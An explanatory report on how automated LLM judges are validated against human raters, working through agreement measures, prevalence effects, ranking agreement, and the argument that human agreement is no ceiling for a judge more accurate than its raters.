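# Validating automated judges of open-ended AI outputs when human raters are weaker than the model

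## What an automated judge is and how it is normally checked against people

An automated judge is an AI system, usually a large language model, that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to rank competing models, filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so a judge's mistakes can affect both published rankings and the models trained with it. Most people who rely on a judge trust it because its verdicts match those of human readers. This agreement is much weaker evidence when the readers cannot tell a good output from a bad one, as is the case for many readers of the proofs, research reports and medical advice that models now write.

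People use automated judges to grade open-ended outputs because these outputs have no answer key. A fraud detector has only a few possible outputs, so a program can compare each one with a label that an analyst recorded beforehand. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that an essay has too many acceptable responses for anyone to list. A tester can partly check computer code by running it, for example by confirming that a function for the greatest common divisor returns 5 for the inputs 15 and 20, but this doesn't work for essays. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that use different words. People can grade essays, but they are slow and expensive.

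Language models quickly became common as judges of generated text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used language models as judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

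### What goes into a judge and what comes out

In the simplest case, a judge is a function. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output being evaluated, *C* is everything supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. *C* normally includes the task and some criteria, often as a rubric (a written list of things to look for), and sometimes a reference answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds that a judge can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

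A judge that grades single answers might return a score from 1 to 10, or a pass or fail. In a pairwise comparison, it receives one question with two answers and returns the better answer or a tie. With a rubric, it can return a yes or no on each item, and the score is the fraction of items satisfied. These forms are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. They also note that a judge that ranks A above B and B above C will not always rank A above C. Validating a model's pairwise verdicts therefore gives weak support for its scores.

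Some newer judges also collect their own evidence before reaching a verdict, for instance by running code or looking up a cited document. This gives them more information, but someone still has to decide whether to believe their verdicts.

### The standard validation

In this report, a rater is a human who scores the same outputs as the judge, and an expert rater is a rater with special competence in the subject. A reference label is the label that researchers compare with the judge's verdict on an item.

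1. Researchers draw a sample of outputs from the models that the judge is going to score, often no more than one or two hundred.
2. Raters score the sample under the same instructions as the judge, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models.
3. The researchers pool the ratings of each item into one reference label. If three raters vote A, A and B, the majority gives A. (Some studies skip this step and compare the judge with each rater in turn, in which case the reference label is one person's opinion.)
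4. They compute agreement, either as the share of items on which judge and reference label match or as a coefficient that allows for lucky matches.
5. They compute the same figure among the raters and treat it as the most that anyone could ask of a judge.
6. If the judge comes close enough, it scores everything else alone.

The procedure never compares a verdict with the correct verdict. It measures agreement and uses it as a proxy for accuracy, which is how often a labeller's verdicts are correct. A labeller's accuracy has a definite value even when nobody can observe it.

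Practice is often looser than the list suggests. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers use a convenient sample, check that agreement passes some threshold, and then discard the human ratings. Kim objects that high agreement does not establish that the judge and raters are measuring the same quality, and that researchers seldom justify their sample size. An overall figure can also hide wide variation. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication in which weighted kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between experts and the judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. These criticisms concern how researchers carry out the comparison. They do not question the raters, and Kim's own remedy assumes that human ratings are the gold standard.

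Of the 679 papers in which Yang and colleagues found an automated judge, only 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human judgments.

### MT-Bench, 2023

Most later validations follow the design of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4, then the strongest model available to the researchers, could stand in for people in judging chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and had six models answer all of them. Then 58 raters, whom the study counted as experts because most were graduate students, compared pairs of anonymous answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, because it tended to favour whichever came first. When its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers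 recorded a tie.

On the first-turn questions, when both had picked a winner, GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater agreed 85% of the time and two randomly chosen raters agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random votes. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random votes. The better-known figures, 85% and 81%, leave out many votes, since excluding ties reduces the comparison between GPT-4 and the raters from 1,343 votes to 859.

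Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge matches human preferences as well as humans match each other. The last step of the procedure followed within the month, when the same group published LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). This public ranking of chatbots included MT-Bench scores based on GPT-4's grading, and the post cited the study as validation for those scores.

Checking a judge against people's votes was reasonable when the judge's purpose was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, because raters can hardly be mistaken about their own preferences. The same check has since been used for questions of correctness, such as whether a proof is valid, where raters can be wrong. MT-Bench already contained some questions of this kind, and raters could open a reference solution for certain mathematics and reasoning questions.

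When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's in the study by Zheng and colleagues, the voting page showed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was sensible. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, and perhaps it can. But the numbers would look the same if fluent arguments had talked raters out of correct votes, and the study had no third source to show which had happened.

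### A validation from 2026

Three years later the routine is much the same, with better statistics. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which models try to find the equations behind scientific data. A judge based on GPT-5.4-mini awards two of the scores. The validity score is the share of scientific constraints that a proposed equation satisfies, and the structure score rates, on five levels, how much of a hidden equation the model has recovered. A second judge, based on GPT-4.1, decides whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matches the published one.

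Huang and colleagues validated the judges on 135 items for each score, 15 from each of nine models. They spread the items evenly across the judge's score levels so that easy cases would not dominate. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every item without seeing the judge's label or the model's name. The reference label was their majority vote, or the median if there was no majority.

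The judges matched the reference label on 89% of the memory items, 92% of the validity checks and 66.7% of the structure items, where nearly all the misses were off by one level. Huang and colleagues then compared the kappa between judge and reference label with the kappas between the ten possible pairs of experts. The judge's kappa was 0.77 for memory, within the expert range of 0.62 to 0.88, and 0.84 for structure, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90. For validity it was 0.82, at the bottom of the expert range of 0.82 to 0.91. Based on these results, Huang and colleagues used the judges to score fourteen models on 118 problems.

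This validation is careful, and the experts who scored structure could see the hidden equation, an advantage most validations lack. Deciding whether two formulas share a form is far easier than finding the law, so these experts' labels deserve more trust than their labels on a free-standing research report would.

Papers differ on how close a judge's agreement with human raters must come to the raters' agreement with each other, and no fixed gap disqualifies a judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports 86.7% agreement between judge and raters and 88.9% among the raters, and treats the two as about equal. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the judge's kappa was 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. *BLUEX v2* still accepts the judge because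 such values count as "substantial" under a common convention.

### When the raters fall behind the model

All of these studies assume that raters can judge the outputs accurately enough. A competence gap exists when raters judge an output less accurately than the task requires because the model exceeds them. Huyen gives an example from mathematics. Most people can see that a first-grader's solution is wrong, but few can spot a wrong solution at doctoral level. Huyen also mentions book summaries. Anyone can reject gibberish, but a rater may have to read the book to check a coherent summary. In that case, the model exceeds the rater more in speed than in understanding, but the labels will still be less accurate if the rater has only twenty minutes.

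How much rater error matters depends on the use. Raters who are right four times out of five may be good enough to establish that one chatbot is far better than another, but their votes are too unreliable to certify dosage advice.

A model outperforming its raters does not by itself show a competence gap, because doing a task and checking it are different skills. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives sudoku as a case where checking is much easier than solving. A person who could never solve a hard puzzle can still confirm that every row, column and box of a completed grid contains each digit once, so raters remain competent to check a model that solves sudoku better than any human.

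The MT-Bench study found the opposite case. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, and the correct total is $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly. As a judge, it was shown two wrong answers, $115 and $295. It correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second answer correct. Seeing that answer had evidently influenced its addition. Across ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 gradings under the default prompt. The grader in this example is a model, but for people too, being able to produce the right answer does not guarantee recognising a wrong one.

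Unlike a completed sudoku grid, open-ended outputs tend not to contain everything a rater needs to check them. If a research report states that no trial has found a certain side effect, any evidence against this is in papers that the report leaves out, and the rater has to look for them. A rater's degree or exam results are therefore only indirect evidence of what matters, which is how often the rater's verdicts are correct. In most validations, nobody knows how often that is.

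Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers, and raters label each one once as correct or incorrect. If the raters are right on 80% of the answers, 200 of the reference labels are wrong, and they look just like the 800 right ones. This average doesn't show whether the raters mostly pass bad answers or mostly fail good ones, or whether a second group of raters would mislabel the same 200.

A judge now marks the same answers, and its verdicts match the raters' labels on 800 of the 1,000. Each answer is either correct or not, so either the judge or the raters are right in each of the 200 mismatches. The judge may have been wrong all 200 times, or it may have been right all 200 times and caught every mistake the raters made. Agreement is 80% in both cases, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

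## What the common measures of agreement count

The agreement rate is the simplest of several measures that researchers report when they validate a judge. Some others correct for matches expected by chance or give credit for near misses, and some compare only the order of the scores. None of these measures uses the correct verdict, so they show only how labellers' verdicts relate to each other.

| Measure | Question it answers |
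|---|---|
| Percent agreement | On what share of items do two labellers give the same verdict? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does their agreement exceed what their label frequencies would produce by luck? |
| Weighted kappa | How far does it exceed luck if a near miss counts as a smaller error than a wide one? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far do any number of labellers agree beyond luck, even if each saw only some items? |
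| Gwet's AC1 | How far does agreement exceed a baseline that stays low when one label dominates? |
| Pearson's *r* | How closely do two sets of scores follow a rising straight line? |
| Spearman's *ρ*, Kendall's *τ* | How similarly do two labellers order the items? |
| Alternative annotator test | Does the judge match the other raters about as well as one more rater would? |

### The coefficients on one table of counts

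Suppose a rater and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as fail, partial or pass.

| | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: fail | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Rater: partial | 4 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| Rater: pass | 1 | 7 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 40 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of items, *P*ₒ = (20 + 18 + 32)/100 = 0.70.

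Two labellers who handed out these labels at random, in the same proportions, would still match on some items. Both would say "fail" on 0.30 × 0.25 of them, "partial" on 0.30 × 0.35 and "pass" on 0.40 × 0.40, which gives an expected agreement *P*ₑ of 0.34. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining room that the actual agreement fills:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.55

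Plain kappa treats a fail marked as a pass no differently from a fail marked as partial. Weighted kappa assigns each mismatch a penalty, often the squared distance between the labels, so one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. It then compares the average penalty with the one that chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − (observed penalty)/(expected penalty) = 1 − 0.33/1.32 = 0.75

The observed penalty comes from 29 one-step mismatches and one two-step mismatch. With linear penalties of 1 and 2, kappa is 0.65. The same 100 pairs of labels can therefore give a kappa of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75 depending on the weighting, so readers need to know which weighting a paper used to interpret its kappa. In *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical questions from Bangladesh, two physicians graded model answers on five levels. They gave the same grade only 62.5% of the time but were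 within one level 93.8% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed share of mismatched pairs (0.30 here) and *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all 200 labels differ (0.66). This gives 0.55, or 0.75 if mismatches are weighted by the squared distance between the labels. Researchers use alpha mostly because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels.

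Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different baseline:

*P*ₑ = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ)

Here *K* is the number of possible labels and *π*ₖ is the average share of items that receive label *k*. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this baseline cannot exceed 0.5. In the example it is 0.33, and AC1 is 0.55.

Kappa, alpha and AC1 coincide here because the labels are spread fairly evenly.

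### When nearly every output passes

The reference answers in *BanTMedQA* came from doctors, and two other doctors checked each of the 2,000 answers. Both accepted 1,804 answers and both rejected 4, so they agreed on 90.4%. They disagreed on the remaining 192, with each rejecting 96 that the other accepted. Because each accepted 95% of the answers overall, the agreement expected by chance was 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement. From these counts, kappa is −0.011, alpha is −0.010 and AC1 is 0.894.

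Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Ahmed and colleagues follow the usual advice by describing kappa as uninformative here and reporting AC1 beside it. But kappa does carry some information. If each side had rejected 100 answers at random, they would have shared about five rejections, and they actually shared four. The table gives no evidence that two physicians can recognise the same bad answer. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this by not claiming high agreement beyond chance.

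AC1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for a judge that ignores the answers. A judge that passes all 2,000 answers without reading them agrees with either side 95% of the time. Its kappa is exactly 0, but its AC1 is 0.95, higher than the physicians' AC1 with each other. Some labellers in published studies also give every item the same label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which checks a system for tracking AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the same label, and relies on AC1 and percent agreement to call the labels reliable. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that many judges gave every reply the same score, which also produced zero agreement.

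*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement. It is calculated from an assumption about how labellers would behave if they had nothing in common. Kappa and AC1 rest on different assumptions, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

The problem grows as models improve. If a judge and a rater are each right on 90% of answers and err independently, they agree 82% of the time whether half or 95% of the answers are good. But as the share of good answers rises from half to 95%, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.25 and AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76, even though both labellers are as accurate as before. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed, that drop in kappa takes the judge from "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80) to "fair" (0.21 to 0.40). *BLUEX v2* relied on this scale to accept its judge. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation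 of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

Some researchers nevertheless choose kappa because they believe it copes with imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives this reason in a study of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Its three judges reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus, so agreement was above chance despite the imbalance. On single criteria, however, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and differences in how rare each kind of failure was may explain part of that spread. When failures are rare, the counts themselves are more informative, especially how many of the outputs that raters failed were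 also failed by the judge.

### Correlation and the generous judge

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient for scores *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ)/√(Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. It equals 1 when all the points lie on one rising straight line. Spearman's *ρ* is the same formula applied to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the two orders match, even if the relation is curved. Kendall's *τ* takes every pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs that the labellers put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the number of pairs (with a correction if there are ties).

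Suppose a rater gives five essays 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 points out of 10, and a judge scores each one two points higher. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all 1, because Pearson's formula subtracts each scorer's own average and the other two use only the order. Percent agreement is 0 and plain kappa is slightly negative. Weighted kappa with squared penalties does count the shift, but is still 0.70. The shift doesn't change which essay comes out best, but with a pass mark of 6, the rater passes two essays and the judge passes four.

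Correlation also worsens when one score dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the extraction of reasoning from court decisions, found a smaller effect on Pearson's *r* than on weighted kappa.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step test based on the difference between correlation and agreement. Three trained raters each compared 1,994 language-model answers to questions from six datasets with reference answers, and scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 judges did the same task. To pass the first step, a judge's scores needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three raters' scores, and 36 judges passed.

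The second step compared each judge's average kappa with the raters' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Each judge received a *z*-score, its average minus the raters' average, divided by the standard deviation of the raters' three pairwise kappas. A judge within one standard deviation of the raters' average counted as "human-like", and a judge further above it as "super-consistent". Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 of the 54 passed. To show why the second step is needed, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45 and its *z*-score is −15.2.

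A very small difference can separate a "super-consistent" judge from a "human-like" one. Bagel-34B counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with 0.806, because the human average and spread shift slightly depending on which judge joins the group. Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistency reflects better judgment or oversimplification, and this cannot be determined from their data. It is also unclear from the data whether GPT-5 Chat, with a correlation of 0.809, judged worse than the older Llama 3 70B, which had the highest correlation in the table at 0.880.

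### Single items and rankings of models

The measures above compare verdicts item by item. Many people who use a judge only want to know which model is better, so they compare two rankings of models, usually with Spearman's *ρ* or Kendall's *τ*. A judge can do well on item-level agreement and badly on ranking agreement, or the reverse.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and automated judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One judge was a simple program that accepted any answer containing the reference text. Its item-level agreement with people was a modest 0.64 on Scott's *π*, a relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the two labellers' pooled frequencies. Yet its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had similar results (0.66 and 0.98). Errors that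 affect every model equally don't change the ranking. If a judge wrongly fails a fifth of every model's good answers, a model with 80% correct scores 64% and a model with 60% correct scores 48%, so they stay in the same order even though both scores are too low. Thakur and colleagues found judges with more than 90% agreement whose scores differed from the human ones by over 10 points.

A judge can agree with raters on most answers and still reverse their ranking of two models if its errors favour one of them. Suppose raters pass 80 of 100 answers from model A and 76 of 100 from model B, and the judge disagrees with them on ten answers from each model. It fails eight of A's answers that the raters passed and passes two that they failed, so A's total falls to 74. It passes eight of B's answers that the raters failed and fails two that they passed, so B's total rises to 82. Agreement is 90%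 for both models, but the judge ranks B above A.

Picking a judge by its item-level agreement is risky if the goal is a leaderboard. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of systems that order search results, the judges agreed with people on individual documents about as well as judges in earlier work had. But they ranked every system based on language models above certain reference orderings that human labels had placed above all of those systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judges both by item-level agreement and by how closely their system rankings matched human ones, and got substantially different orders.

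Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five automated judges decide 4,000 comparisons between answers from nine models. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's *τ* with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
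| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Han and Kim had predicted that the median *τ* would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.89 means that the judge and the voters order two pairs differently, and a *τ* of 0.67 means that they order six differently. The study's design partly explains the low kappas. The sample excluded votes for a tie, but the judges declared ties on 12% to 22% of the comparisons, and each tie counted as a mismatch. Each comparison also had only one user's vote, which is noisy. Averaging many votes removes much of that noise, which helps to explain how a judge with a kappa of 0.27 can rank models almost as the voters do.

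The two cheap judges at the top of the table agreed more closely with the voters than the much stronger Opus 5.5 did. Han and Kim take this only as a sign that the two judges' preferences resemble those of Arena users, not as evidence that their verdicts are more correct.

High agreement between two automated judges is even weaker evidence. *EUDAIMONIA* replaced its judge with other models and the ranking of the tested models barely changed (Spearman's *ρ* of at least 0.96), but judges with a shared bias would also produce similar rankings. On one measure in the counterspeech study, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with another language model but 0.21 with the human experts.

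### The alternative annotator test

Correlation and kappa have no built-in threshold for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no procedure for making that decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater, *j*. On each item, compute the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches rater *j*'s. (For numerical scores, the test uses the distance to the others' scores.)
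2. Let *ρ*ⱼ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as rater *j*, and *ρ*ⱼ(human) the share on which rater *j* does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance *ε* from the human's figure, because a judge is cheaper than a person. A *t*-test then checks whether *ρ*ⱼ(judge) is significantly greater than *ρ*ⱼ(human) − *ε*.
4. Repeat this for every rater. Several tests raise the risk of a lucky win, so apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
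5. The winning rate *ω* is the share of raters that the judge beats. If *ω* is at least 0.5, the judge passes.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the allowance, *ε*. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge matches the remaining raters better than rater 1 does on 10, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. Then *ρ*₁(judge) is 0.82 and *ρ*₁(human) is 0.90. With *ε* = 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.70, and it does so with a *p*-value of about 0.01 before the correction. With *ε* = 0.1, it has to beat 0.80, and 0.82 is not significantly higher. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. In their experiments, nearly every judge passed when *ε* was above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05.

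They applied the test to six models (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3) on ten datasets. Two datasets involve images, which Llama and Mistral could not process. The last column gives the results with a plain prompt.

| Dataset and task | Raters | *ε* | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
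| LGBTeen: emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: questions about climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
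| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority vote on 68% of the items but beat none of the three experts. Each expert had only about 80 items, so this result may reflect a lack of data more than a poor judge.

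The prevalence problem also appeared in SummEval. Mistral v3 had the weakest correlation with the raters (0.12) but the best average *ρ*ⱼ(judge). The raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral gave it about as often, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge that would do best on their test is one that repeats the raters' majority vote on every item for categories, or their average for numerical scores. So if most raters miss a flaw in a proof, a judge that spots it does worse than one that repeats their mistake. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could make a judge look good by choosing weak raters, and they ask everyone who uses the test to report how well the raters agree. This reveals when raters contradict each other, but not when they make the same mistakes.

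*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap over many random resamples. The judge passes if the swap raises disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by significantly less than 10%. Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with step-by-step prompting.

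Omar and colleagues describe agreement as only a proxy for being right. They could check it against known correct labels on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which consists of small photographs of things like cats and trucks. The average human rater was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test therefore picked out accurate judges on a task that people do almost perfectly. In simulations where humans and judge shared a bias, it still passed fewer than 5% of the judges that were noisier than the humans, but Omar and colleagues list shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

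## Agreement among humans as a ceiling for the judge

Researchers who follow the standard validation treat agreement among raters as a human ceiling for the judge, whichever measure they report. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Raters agree with each other on only some of the items, say 68%.
2. They disagree on the rest because the task is hard or the instructions are vague, and the judge faces the same task and instructions.
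3. So a judge cannot agree with a rater more often than another rater does.
4. A judge that reaches 68% is therefore as good as a judge can be.

The first two steps are often true, but the third does not follow from them. Disagreement between two raters includes both raters' mistakes, while disagreement between a rater and a very accurate judge includes almost only the rater's. The fourth treats agreement as accuracy.

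Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the idea that agreement among humans sets a ceiling on machine performance. They quote six papers that assert the ceiling without citing a source, and a professional search service found no source either. Some of the six make a more modest claim than others. Gale, Church and Yarowsky wrote, correctly, that unreliable human judgments limit how well researchers can measure a system. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim went further and wrongly called average agreement an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier.

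### What imperfect labellers can agree on

Suppose each item has two possible labels, one of them correct. A rater is right with probability *h* and a judge with probability *j*. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*)

Two raters who are each right on 80% of items agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of them. A judge that is never wrong agrees with each of them on 80% of items. The majority vote of three such raters is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of items, so the perfect judge agrees with the vote that often.

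| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with one 80% rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 89.6% |

In this example, a judge that is as accurate as a rater agrees with a single rater 68% of the time, and any better judge exceeds that figure. But a judge that is less accurate than the raters, at only 73%, also agrees with their majority vote 68% of the time. Researchers therefore set too low a threshold when they compare a judge's agreement with a pooled label to the agreement between single raters, as Huang and colleagues did for their judges of scientific equations.

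The weaker the raters, the less their agreement with a judge depends on the judge's accuracy. The formula for agreement can be rearranged as (1 − *h*) + (2*h* − 1)*j*, where *h* is the raters' accuracy and *j* is the judge's. If the raters are 80% accurate, each extra percentage point of judge accuracy adds 0.6 points of agreement. If they are 60% accurate, it adds 0.2 points, and if they guess at random, it adds nothing.

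Boguslav and Cohen collected, from six papers, 20 real systems that exceeded the supposed ceiling. One of the tasks was detecting deception in recordings from real trials. People did only slightly better than chance at it, and a decision tree scored significantly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random according to the same probabilities, and a model learned from their combined labels. The model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16. On borderline items the annotators' labels varied by chance, but the model always chose the more likely label. This result also weakens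 Ngai and Yarowsky's older claim, in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, that a system trained on annotators' labels cannot exceed the annotators' own agreement with an expert standard. A model can average out random mistakes in its training labels, but it will learn the mistakes that annotators make consistently.

In a second set of simulations, the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, and the model's lead grew as those thresholds moved further apart. The model had learned a threshold between theirs, so it agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. That would happen whichever annotator had the right threshold, or if neither did, so exceeding human agreement does not prove that a judge is more accurate than the humans. Richie and colleagues suspect that people believed in the ceiling for so long partly because most models used to fall short of it.

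*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares a language-model annotation pipeline with three domain experts. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations and with the pipeline on 95.7%, and the paper concludes that the pipeline's quality is comparable to theirs. If all errors were independent and the experts equally accurate, these rates would imply an accuracy of about 96% for the experts and above 99% for the pipeline, so the paper's conclusion would understate the pipeline's quality. But if the pipeline tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, its accuracy could be much lower. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics, argues that human labels can no longer be an unquestioned gold standard once models match or exceed human reliability.

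Agreement among raters does limit how accurate the raters themselves can be. If two raters are each right on a share *h* of items, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right on at least *h*² of the items. They agree on all of those, so *h* is at most the square root of their agreement rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) extends this limit to the average accuracy of a panel. For raters who agree 68% of the time, the limit is about 82.5%, slightly above the 80% in the example.

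Xu and colleagues also prove that a judge's agreement with a pooled label is a lower bound on the judge's accuracy, provided that where the pooled label is wrong, the judge is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. In the example, the perfect judge agrees with the majority 89.6% of the time. This is above the raters' limit of 82.5%, and above the strict version of that limit for three raters, 88.7%. The two bounds together would therefore show that the judge beats the average rater, without anyone knowing the correct labels. The proof does not apply to a judge that usually repeats the raters' mistakes.

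### The ceiling for correlations

Numerical scores have a true ceiling, but it is higher than the correlation between two raters. The reliability *R* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items, with the rest being noise. It equals the correlation between two sets of scores that similar raters produce independently. Spearman's attenuation formula shows how noise on either side lowers a correlation:

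*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*(judge) × *R*(raters))

A perfect judge has no noise and a true correlation of 1 with the raters, so its observed correlation with either rater is √*R*, where *R* is the correlation between the two raters. Since *R* is below 1, √*R* is larger than *R*. If two raters correlate at 0.50, a perfect judge correlates with either of them at 0.71.

Averaging over several raters removes some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters, where *R*₁ is the reliability of one:

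*R*ₖ = *kR*₁/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

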